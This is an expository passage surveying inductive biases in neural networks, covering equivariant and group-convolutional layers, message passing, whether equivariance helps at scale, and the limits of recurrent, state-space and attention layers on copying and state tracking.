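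In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) also showed that if the possible elements are countable, any invariant function of a set has the form $\rho\left(\sum_x \phi(x)\right)$. It applies $\phi$ to each element, adds up the results and applies $\rho$ to the sum. They trained a network of this form to add up handwritten digits, using sets of at most ten images labelled only with their total. On larger sets, it was much more accurate than recurrent networks, which read the images in sequence. With 50 images, it got about 40% of the totals wrong, roughly the error rate expected if it misread 1% of the digits.

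### Group convolution and message passing

An ordinary convolutional layer is not equivariant to rotation. For example, the filter $(-1, 1, 0)$ marks places where brightness increases from left to right. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, brightness in those places increases vertically, and the filter outputs zero. Cohen and Welling apply every filter in all four orientations. Turning the picture by 90 degrees then turns the four outputs and moves each one to the position for the next orientation.

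In later layers, the input has a value $f(h)$ for every combination $h$ of position and orientation. A general linear layer computes $y(g) = \sum_h W(g,h) f(h)$, and equivariance requires $W(ug, uh) = W(g,h)$ for every $u$ in the group. Choosing $u = g^{-1}$, the reverse of $g$, gives $W(g,h) = W(e, g^{-1}h)$, where $e$ is the transformation that changes nothing. The weight thus depends only on $g^{-1}h$, the position and orientation of the input relative to the output, and the layer becomes a *group convolution*:

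$$y(g) = \sum_h \psi(g^{-1}h)\, f(h).$$

For shifts alone, $g^{-1}h$ is just the difference $h - g$, and the formula reduces to ordinary convolution.

On a dataset of randomly rotated handwritten digits, group convolutions cut the test error of a seven-layer network from 5.03% to 2.28%, with about the same number of weights. A version that kept only the strongest response across the four orientations after every layer reached 3.21%. This made its features invariant to rotation from the first layer, so later layers could not use the relative orientations of a digit's parts.

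Cohen and Welling also tested group convolutions on CIFAR-10, where rotation is not a true symmetry because most objects appear upright. Group convolutions with rotations and reflections still reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. When the training data included flipped and slightly shifted copies, the error fell less, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

Graphs have the same symmetry as sets, with the connections as additional input. Let each row of a matrix $H$ describe one point, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if points $i$ and $j$ have a connection and 0 otherwise. Renumbering the points with a permutation matrix $P$ turns $H$ into $PH$ and $A$ into $PAP^\top$, so an equivariant layer must satisfy

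$$f(PH, PAP^\top) = P f(H, A).$$

A simple solution replaces the sum over all objects in the layer for sets with a sum over neighbours, which gives $f(H,A) = \lambda H + \gamma A H$. The condition holds because $P^\top P$ is the identity, so $PAP^\top PH = PAH$.

*Message passing* replaces the fixed multiples $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ with small networks. *Utility of Equivariant Message Passing in Cortical Mesh Segmentation* (2022) sets out the usual procedure:

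1. For each connection, a network $\phi_e$ computes a message $m_{ij} = \phi_e(h_i, h_j)$ from the descriptions of the two points.
2. Each point adds up the messages from its neighbours to get $m_i$.
3. A second network updates the point's description to $\phi_h(h_i, m_i)$.

The layer is equivariant because every point uses the same two networks and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

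Using only neighbours again adds an assumption of locality. *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (2018) works out every equivariant linear layer that takes one number for each pair of points and returns a new number for each pair. Such a layer has 15 free parameters whatever the size of the graph, one for each way the two input points and two output points can coincide or differ. Networks built from these layers can approximate any message-passing network.

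### Whether the advantage lasts at scale

The main alternative to equivariant layers is data augmentation, for example training on randomly rotated copies of the data. Augmentation is a soft bias because it does not restrict the hypothesis space, and the trained network is normally only approximately equivariant. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) describes one theoretical exception, in which the average of infinitely many networks, each trained on every transformed copy, is exactly equivariant.

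Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to help when data are scarce and to matter less as data and compute grow, in line with what Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects move under gravity and collide. A network had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. If the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is rotated, shifted or reflected, the correct prediction changes in the same way.

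They compared an ordinary transformer with GATr, an equivariant transformer of similar design. Both networks treat the triangles on the objects' surfaces as an unordered set and are therefore equivariant to permutations, so the comparison concerns only geometric symmetry.

One series of experiments held training compute at a nominal $10^{18}$ operations and varied the amount of distinct data by five orders of magnitude. Without augmentation, the equivariant transformer beat the ordinary one, especially with little data. Augmentation closed the gap when training passed through a small dataset thousands of times, since the ordinary transformer then saw each scene in many orientations. When training used every scene only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

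In another series, data were practically unlimited and compute $C$ ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The best achievable loss fell as $C^{-0.268}$ for the ordinary transformer and $C^{-0.236}$ for the equivariant one. The confidence intervals of these powers, called *scaling exponents*, overlap. At every compute budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. This is a large difference, because the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.268}$) to halve its loss.

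Some of the equivariant transformer's lead may disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations with an idealised formula, but models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant transformer was particularly prone to leaving the hardware idle. The researchers expect better code to help, but say ordinary transformers may remain easier to run efficiently.

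Augmentation has done worse in other comparisons. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), augmentation alone never reached the target accuracy in conditions where an equivariant network did. But the test favoured the equivariant network, because its last layers in effect averaged over all transformed versions of an input, while the augmented network processed only one.

*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports experiments in which networks predicted the effect of fluid motion too fine for a simulation's grid. An equivariant convolutional network beat one trained with data augmentation at every dataset size. When the networks had input from only a single point, the equivariant one did worse than the others, probably because that input held too little information for symmetry to help.

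Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. Their networks receive the types and positions of a molecule's atoms and predict its energy and the force on each atom, replacing expensive quantum-mechanical calculations. The training set had 34 million samples, and in the main experiments each network saw every sample once. All four networks use message passing between atoms, but they handle geometry differently. The last column below follows from the exponents:

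| Network | Geometric information | Compute exponent | Extra compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no symmetry imposed | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors, which capture finer angular detail than vectors | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

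Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured compute in training hours on identical hardware. The high-order equivariant networks still scaled better than the unconstrained one, so the result doesn't depend on an idealised count of operations.

Symmetry may not be responsible for the whole effect. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents differ from each other far more than EGNN's differs from the unconstrained network's. The richness of the geometric information seems to matter at least as much as equivariance. A test within a single architecture also suggests this, since raising the highest order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 improved its exponent.

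Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested whether an unconstrained network could get the same benefit from a different loss. They added a *symmetry loss*, which measures the network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This left the compute exponent unchanged, and because each molecule required six times as much compute, the network did worse for a given compute budget.

Augmentation helped when data were scarce. When trained on only 1% of the training set, repeated 100 times, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted. Random rotations prevented this and restored the exponent of about 0.14. Rotated copies were thus about as good as new molecules, but eSEN's lead still kept growing.

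Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that their experiments were small by industrial standards, and the largest models had to fit on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor. They tried only one form of symmetry loss. They also left out two serious alternatives: pretraining on artificially disturbed structures, which the unconstrained force field Orb uses, and methods that make any network equivariant by first rotating the input to a standard orientation.

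Both studies found that additional data help equivariant networks more than unconstrained ones, but their results for model size differ. In the collision task, loss fell faster with added parameters for the ordinary transformer (exponent 0.909) than for the equivariant one (0.348). In the force-field task, it fell faster for the equivariant networks (0.82 for eSEN) than for the unconstrained one (0.28). As a result, the gap between the two kinds of network stays roughly constant in the collision study and widens in the force-field study.

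Ngo and Ravanbakhsh caution that the tasks are not directly comparable. The results may differ because the collision task becomes less geometric as the loss falls. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr can represent free movement and gravity very efficiently, but that detecting collisions precisely requires a lot of ordinary computation. In a molecule, distances and angles probably remain important at every level of accuracy.

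The architectures differ as well. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used message passing because ordinary transformers were unstable on their task, and their four networks differ from one another more than the two transformers do. The factor of 2 is probably the better estimate of the contribution of geometric symmetry alone, though it comes from a single task. The force-field exponents are more useful for choosing among complete architectures.

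### Strong systems that dropped equivariance

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, had a final module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains this choice by noting that even a slight rotation gives a protein entirely different coordinates, although it is still the same molecule. AlphaFold 3 instead has a diffusion module that works on raw atomic coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing" (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). During training, this module receives randomly rotated and shifted input.

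Abramson and colleagues had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's module reduced accuracy only modestly. Keeping that complexity would also have made other kinds of molecule harder to handle. AlphaFold 3 predicts proteins and their complexes more accurately than its predecessor and can also predict structures containing DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This is strong evidence that a leading system can do without equivariant layers. Whether dropping them improved accuracy is unclear, because the rest of the network and the training procedure also changed.

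During training, AlphaFold 3 rotates and shifts the true and predicted structures into alignment before measuring the error, so the loss doesn't depend on the prediction's orientation. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, which describes a similar model, a network trained this way could in principle reach almost zero loss and still fail to generate realistic structures.

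Several other systems have replaced equivariant layers with augmentation. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) list examples in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, including MCF, which generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, and TransIP, which learns force fields. Their own experiments suggest that transformers are unusually good at learning the symmetries these systems need.

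Researchers trained a small transformer, with two blocks and no information about the order of its inputs, to classify shapes given as sets of points. Each shape appeared in a limited number of transformed copies. The transformer quickly learned to ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale, which preserve angles. It needed many more copies to learn to ignore stretching and shearing, which distort angles, and its accuracy stayed lower even then. On a dataset of everyday objects, combinations such as rotation plus shift were also harder to learn than either alone.

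The transformer generalised to larger shifts, rotations and changes of scale than those in its training data, doing nearly as well as PointNet, a specialised network with modules that can learn to turn shapes to a standard orientation. A network of the Deep Sets type, trained on the same shifted copies, fell almost to chance accuracy on larger shifts. How well augmentation works evidently depends on the architecture.

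Santos-Escriche and colleagues also looked for the mechanisms inside the transformers. An attention layer gives each pair of points a score $x_i^\top B x_j$, where $B$ comes from learned weights, and the scores determine how much each point draws on the others. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, rotation does not change the score, because it depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. A less regular $B$ can also keep attention unchanged under rotation for the shapes in the data, because attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores. In the trained transformers, the attention pattern stayed nearly the same as a shape rotated.

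With shifts, the points' attention tended to concentrate on a single landmark point, and the layer's output pointed roughly opposite to its input. This would be expected if the network subtracts the landmark's position and works with relative coordinates. Normalisation, a standard step that rescales each point's numbers to a common size, removes much of the effect of changes in scale.

The networks were small, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not intervene on the mechanisms to test whether they cause the invariance. Still, the results change how to interpret the success of AlphaFold 3 and similar systems, because a plain transformer appears to have a soft bias towards rotations, shifts and changes of scale, which are common symmetries in science. Augmentation may work less well for other symmetries or with other architectures.

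### The cost of a false symmetry

Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9. A classifier that is invariant to 180-degree rotation must give both the same label, so it will get at least one of them wrong no matter how much data it is trained on.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the minimum error. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. An invariant classifier has to choose one label per orbit, and the best it can do is choose the most common one. With a finite number of inputs,

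$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O} \Big( p(O) - \max_y\, p(O, y) \Big),$$

where $p(O)$ is the probability that an input belongs to the orbit and $p(O,y)$ the probability that it also has label $y$. If all ten digits are equally common, sixes and nines make up 20% of the data. Half of them must be wrong, so the error is at least 10%. The same formula applies to the number-of-ones learner when the target copies the first bit. One input in each of two orbits has the minority label, so with all eight inputs equally likely, the error can never fall below 25%.

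On printed digits, a network invariant to 90-degree rotations and reflections reached 92.5% accuracy, against 96.62% for an ordinary convolutional network. It classified only 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines correctly, but it roughly matched or outperformed the ordinary network on the other digits. Wang and colleagues think it exceeded the theoretical limit of 90% because a rotated 9 is not exactly a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for 2, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

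Careless augmentation would cause the same mistakes by labelling upside-down sixes as 6. But augmentation is easier to correct, because an engineer can choose different transformations for different classes.

A false symmetry does no such damage if the transformed inputs never occur. Upside-down trucks are rare in CIFAR-10, so a network that must treat them like upright ones loses little, and it may benefit from recognising edges and textures in every orientation. This would explain Cohen and Welling's improvement on that dataset.

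But a built-in symmetry can make a problem harder even when it never produces conflicting labels. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never appeared in the data. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time. A network equivariant to mirror reflection, which could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side, succeeded 71.5% of the time.

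## Recurrence, state-space layers and attention: assumptions about sequences

Word order changes the meaning of a sentence, so a network that ignored it would wrongly treat reordered sentences as equivalent. The main sequence layers all take account of order but carry information forward differently. A recurrent layer compresses all earlier inputs into a state of fixed size, which suits tasks that need a running summary. An attention layer keeps the earlier inputs and searches through them, so it suits tasks that need an exact detail from far back. Many recent language models contain both kinds of layer.

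### Recurrence, with and without linearity

A recurrent layer reads the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one at a time and updates a state $h$, a list of numbers:

$$h_t = \sigma(A h_{t-1} + B x_t), \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

The matrices do not depend on $t$, so the layer applies the same rule at every step. It shares weights over time, much as convolution shares weights over positions. The state is all that the layer keeps of the past, so if two histories lead to the same state, the same later inputs will produce the same outputs for both.

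A softer assumption is that recent inputs matter more. The effect of $x_j$ on $h_t$ passes through $t-j$ further updates. With a single-number state, no $\sigma$ and $A = 0.9$, an input's effect shrinks to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its original size after 50 steps. With $A = 1.1$, it grows 117-fold. The gradients contain the same products, so training has trouble linking an output to a distant input. The assumption is only a preference, because setting $A = 1$ would preserve the input indefinitely.

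*State-space layers* leave $\sigma$ out of the update and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the general form as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

In S4, an early design, $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the same at every step. In Mamba, a later one, they depend on the current input, but $A_t$ is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by its own factor.

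Linearity makes training faster. Writing $b_t$ for $B_t x_t$, two steps in a row give

$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which has the same form as one step. A computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so process 1,024 inputs in about ten rounds. With $\sigma$ between the steps this shortcut fails, and the computer normally has to take them one after another. Linearity costs some ability to keep track of a changing situation, though how much depends on which matrices $A_t$ the layer allows.

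### Attention and the encoding of position

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each input $x_i$: a *query* $q_i$, a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is an average of values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

The *softmax* turns the scores into weights. Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant. The formula does not include the distance between positions, so attention by itself does not assume locality.

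It also ignores order. Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs, so that the scores are $XBX^\top$ for some learned matrix $B$ and the layer computes $f(X) = \mathrm{softmax}(XBX^\top)XW$. For any permutation matrix $P$,

$$\begin{aligned} f(PX) &= \mathrm{softmax}(P\,XBX^\top P^\top)\,PXW \\ &= P\,\mathrm{softmax}(XBX^\top)\,P^\top P\,XW = P f(X). \end{aligned}$$

The layer is therefore permutation-equivariant, and the word "dog" gets the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

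Most language models add a *causal mask*, which lets position $i$ attend only to positions up to $i$. This breaks attention's symmetry under reordering. Suppose a sequence starts with a marker whose value is 1, every other value is 0 and all attention scores are equal. The output at position $i$ is then $1/i$, which identifies the position. A causal transformer can therefore recover order without explicit position information, though most designs include it.

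The original transformer added a different vector $p_i$ to the input at each position. Unless these vectors happen to be similar for neighbouring positions, this assumes nothing about distance. Newer designs act on the attention scores instead. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, compared four options:

| Encoding | What it does | Assumption about distance |
|---|---|---|
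| NoPE | Nothing, leaving only the causal mask | None |
| RoPE | Rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions | Position affects a score only through the distance between query and key |
| ALiBi | Subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance | Nearby inputs matter more |
| Hard-ALiBi | Limits some heads to the last $m$ positions and leaves others unrestricted | Some heads need only nearby inputs, others need them all |

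(*Heads* are copies of the attention formula with separate weights, which run side by side in one layer.)

In RoPE, if the angle grows by 10 degrees per position, the rotations at positions 3 and 5 differ by 20 degrees, and so do those at 103 and 105. RoPE therefore has the shift symmetry of convolution without its small windows. ALiBi adds a soft bias towards locality. With a penalty of 0.5 per position, an input ten places back gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the weight of an equally good match at the current position. A strong enough match can still outweigh this penalty. Hard-ALiBi imposes a hard bias on the heads concerned by excluding inputs beyond a cut-off, however well they match.

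### Copying needs memory that grows

A recurrent model with a fixed-size state cannot accurately copy every string if there are more possible strings than states. For example, a three-bit state has eight possible values, but there are 16 four-bit strings, so some of them must leave the model in the same state. The model produces its copy from the state alone, so strings that share a state get the same copy, and at most eight of the 16 copies can be right.

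Jelassi and colleagues give a general lower bound on the probability of a copying error. If the state has $|S|$ possible values and the strings are uniformly random, with $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$, the probability of a wrong copy is at least $1 - |S|/D^L$. The proof limits only the size of the model's state. The model can have any number of weights, and its update rule can be nonlinear and take any amount of time to compute, so the result covers ordinary recurrent layers as well as state-space layers. The bound does depend on the strings being random, because predictable text takes less room to store.

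Attention can copy a string by lookup. Suppose the input is "cabad" and the model has written "ca" so far. The last letter written, "a", appears twice in the input, followed once by "b" and once by "d". The last two letters, "ca", appear only once, followed by "b", which is the correct next letter. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this with the last $n$ symbols, and that it fails only if some run of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. With 26 letters, strings of length 300 and $n = 5$, it is under 0.8%.

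This transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its working memory grows in proportion to the length because it stores a key and a value for every symbol. Given the bound for fixed states, no model could use much less memory on random strings.

The bound alone would rarely limit a real model. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that language models read, from a vocabulary of 50,000. But the gap between transformers and state-space models appears at far shorter lengths. When they trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights each to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models.

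The same weakness appeared in models already trained on text. Given a phone book with at least 70 entries and asked for one person's number, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models are generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting text. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, reduced copying accuracy for both kinds of model but much more for Mamba. So the fixed-size state seems to bias the model against copying even when the text is well within the state's capacity, because training doesn't find a good way to use that capacity.

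The order of the question and the text also matters for models with a fixed-size state. In one task, the model had to find a short key in a string and report what followed it. These models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the key was given after the string, but they generalised perfectly when it was given first, because they could store the key and ignore everything that did not match.

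### State tracking

State tracking means computing the result of a series of updates. Its simplest case is parity, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). A recurrent layer can compute parity with a single number $h$ that starts at 0, stays the same when the input is 0 and changes to $1 - h$ when the input is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value is correct because the input contains three ones.

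This update is linear, with $A_t = -1$ and $b_t = 1$ whenever the input is 1. But Mamba and most other linear recurrences used in practice only allow values of $A_t$ between 0 and 1. If $A_t$ is 0.5 and every input is 1, the state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and on towards 2. Rounding eventually makes successive states identical, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

Sarrof and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem for diagonal linear recurrences, and Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended it to linear recurrences in general in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. The *eigenvalues* of a matrix are the factors by which it multiplies certain directions, and for a diagonal matrix they are the numbers on the diagonal. With finite precision and a fixed number of layers, a linear recurrence can compute parity at every length only if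 at least one update matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

Widening the allowed range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$ fixes this and adds no computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. A transformer performed at chance, and so did Mamba and DeltaNet (a linear recurrence with non-diagonal matrices) with the original range. With the wider range, Mamba and DeltaNet were both perfect in the best of three runs.

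Tracking how objects are rearranged is harder than computing parity, because the order of the inputs matters. Swapping the first two of A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. With five or more objects, this problem is as hard as any in a large family of state-tracking tasks, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a model for all of them. Merrill and colleagues give a chess example in which twelve moves exchange two pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged. A program that can follow any chess game, with moves given as starting and target squares, can therefore also track any sequence of swaps.

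Merrill and colleagues prove that transformers, S4 and Mamba cannot solve the problem for five objects at every length. The proof uses circuits, networks of simple logic gates. A class called TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input, provided that the number of gates grows only polynomially. Earlier work had placed transformers in this class, and Merrill and colleagues add S4 and Mamba. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. The theorem makes four assumptions:

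- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.
- The number of bits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which is a widely held conjecture.
- Rounding errors are small enough that computing the states one by one and computing them all at once give the same answer.

The theorem does not rule out a solution for any particular input length. A model can also avoid the theorem's limit by using more layers for longer inputs, as looped transformers in effect do by repeating the same layers.

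The limit comes from the simple matrices in S4 and Mamba more than from linearity. Shallow circuits can multiply diagonal matrices, because this only requires multiplying separate lists of numbers, but multiplying general matrices is harder. Merrill and colleagues show that a single linear layer can track five objects if each input can select an arbitrary matrix. Such a layer can still be parallelised, although using a full matrix for every input takes a lot of computation.

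DeltaNet offers a cheaper way out. Its update matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$, where the list of numbers $k$ has length 1. For $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the two values of $\beta$ at the ends of the original and the extended range give

$$\beta = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

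The left matrix replaces the first two entries of the state with their average, which erases the difference between them. The right matrix swaps the two entries. The original DeltaNet limits $\beta$ to at most 1, and letting it reach 2 gives the wider range of eigenvalues.

A permutation that moves $k$ objects is a product of at most $k-1$ swaps. Grazzi and colleagues use this to prove that one layer can track any system with finitely many states and reversible updates, if each update matrix can be a product of enough such factors. Four factors are enough for five objects. With more layers, these models can simulate any finite-state machine, though the construction may need exponentially many layers. These results assume finite precision and don't depend on a conjecture about circuits.

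Standard DeltaNet has only one factor per input, and the experiments reflect this. When every update was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track five objects. When the updates were arbitrary permutations, every model in the comparison failed even at the training length of 32. Spreading each permutation over four tokens gave a five-layer DeltaNet four factors per permutation, and it succeeded on sequences of up to about 50 permutations.

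*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that a linear recurrence can track $n$ objects with a state of only $n-1$ dimensions if every update is known. If some updates are uncertain and the model stores a probability for each possible arrangement, it needs $n!$ numbers, which for five objects means 120 instead of 4.

### Functions that transformers can represent but hardly ever learn

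In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, while one layer was enough for an ordinary recurrent network. This fits their theorem, but the three architectures also needed more layers for another set of order-dependent updates that does lie in TC⁰. For this second set, either they cannot represent a solution with a fixed number of layers, or they can and training doesn't find it.

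For transformers and parity, the second explanation is correct. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that computes parity at every length, but they could not get training to find such a solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the number of input bits that affect the output. The *average sensitivity* of a function is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs:

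| Function | With three bits | With $n$ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | $n$ |
| Majority (are most bits 1?) | 1.5 | about $\sqrt{n}$ |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

An attention layer computes weighted averages. If it spreads its weight evenly over 100 bits, each bit contributes only a hundredth of the result, yet for parity, changing any one bit has to reverse the output. The network can amplify the small difference with large weights or with *layer normalisation*, which divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation and so greatly magnifies them if they are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, the weights, the amplification from layer normalisation, or both must grow with the length of the input. Such a solution is fragile because a slight change in the weights alters the standard deviation and removes most of the amplification.

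To make this precise, they measure how much the output changes when all the weights $\theta$ move a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho} \big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the transformer's output for an input of $n$ bits. A solution where $L_{\rho,n}$ is large is a *sharp minimum* of the loss, a narrow minimum that training can easily miss. For a function with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, Hahn and Rofin prove that on very long inputs $L_{\rho,n}$ is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, however small $\rho$ is. For parity this bound is 1, the same squared error as always answering 0. For majority and the first bit the bound approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't predict any difficulty.

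The theorem assumes that the transformer is more than 12 times as wide as it is deep, and its exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks exponentially with width. The weights may depend on input length only if their size stays bounded. The theorem covers transformers without a causal mask, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether masked transformers face the same limits. It describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes.

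Their experiments with transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits suggest that the effect appears even at short lengths. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At length 25, some training runs learned parity, and sharpness shot up just as the loss fell.

Low sensitivity also acts as a soft bias when several functions fit the data. Hahn and Rofin took random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones when measured across all 1,024 inputs, and their sensitivity was lower with fewer training examples. Whether this bias helps depends on the target function, and it doesn't help with random functions.

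Parity becomes easy if the transformer writes down intermediate results. At each step it only has to combine the next bit with the last result it wrote, so the sensitivity is 2 at any input length. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness in this version even at lengths around 300. The written results serve as a recurrent state. The limits on parity and permutations therefore apply to transformers that answer in a single pass, and constrain language models less when they write out their reasoning.

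### Sequences longer than those in training

A model that has learned the right procedure should also be able to apply it to longer inputs. Recurrent layers have an advantage here in state tracking, because a rule that is correct for one update can be repeated indefinitely. By contrast, Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that even if training brings a transformer very close to a solution for parity that works at every length, the remaining difference in the weights will make it fail once the inputs are long enough.

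*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports a related failure within the range of training lengths. On permutations of five objects, transformers learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length, and so did Mamba to a lesser extent. Training a transformer on sequences of ten updates seems to help it little on sequences of eleven, so it needs examples of both. Similarly, a locally connected network has to learn the same pattern again for each part of an image.

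Transformers, however, do better at copying. Jelassi and colleagues trained several models on strings of up to 50 tokens until all of them copied perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and of an LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on the position encoding. NoPE and ALiBi did much better than RoPE, probably because longer distances produce combinations of RoPE's rotations that did not occur in training. Hard-ALiBi was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

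Hard-ALiBi suits the lookup procedure especially well because heads with a short window can collect the last few symbols, while unrestricted heads can search for a match anywhere. The trained network appears to work this way. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated runs of symbols in the strings, runs of up to four made little difference, but accuracy fell with runs of five or more, as expected if the lookup uses about five symbols. Jelassi and colleagues designed the encoding with copying in mind, so its success there is weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary text.

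### Language models that mix layers

Fixed states and attention have complementary weaknesses, which is one reason to combine them. Cost is another. Most current hybrids pair ordinary attention with either state-space layers or *linear attention*, which replaces $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$ with a product $\varphi(q_i)^\top \varphi(k_j)$ for some function $\varphi$. The query then moves outside the sums:

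$$o_i = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \varphi(k_j)^\top\big)\, \varphi(q_i)}{\big(\sum_{j \le i} \varphi(k_j)\big)^\top \varphi(q_i)}.$$

The layer needs to keep only the two sums, which it can update after each token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) therefore treats it as a recurrent layer with a state of $d^2 + d$ numbers per head, where $d$ is the length of a key. With $d = 128$, the state has 16,512 numbers. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for each token, or 256 numbers, so its storage exceeds the recurrent state after 65 tokens. At 262,144 tokens it stores about 67 million numbers per head, about 4,000 times as many as the recurrent layer.

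*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes two small hybrid models that arrange their layers differently. One, from the Qwen family, has 752 million weights and 24 layers. Eighteen of these use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose whole state can also decay, and six use ordinary attention. The other, from the Falcon family, has 521 million weights and 36 blocks, each of which runs a Mamba-2 layer and an attention layer side by side. Jamba, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4.0 are also hybrids.

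Only six of the Qwen model's 24 layers store keys and values for every token, so the memory that grows with the text is a quarter of what it would be with attention in every layer. This makes the model much cheaper to run on texts near its limit of 262,144 tokens, but saves little on short ones.

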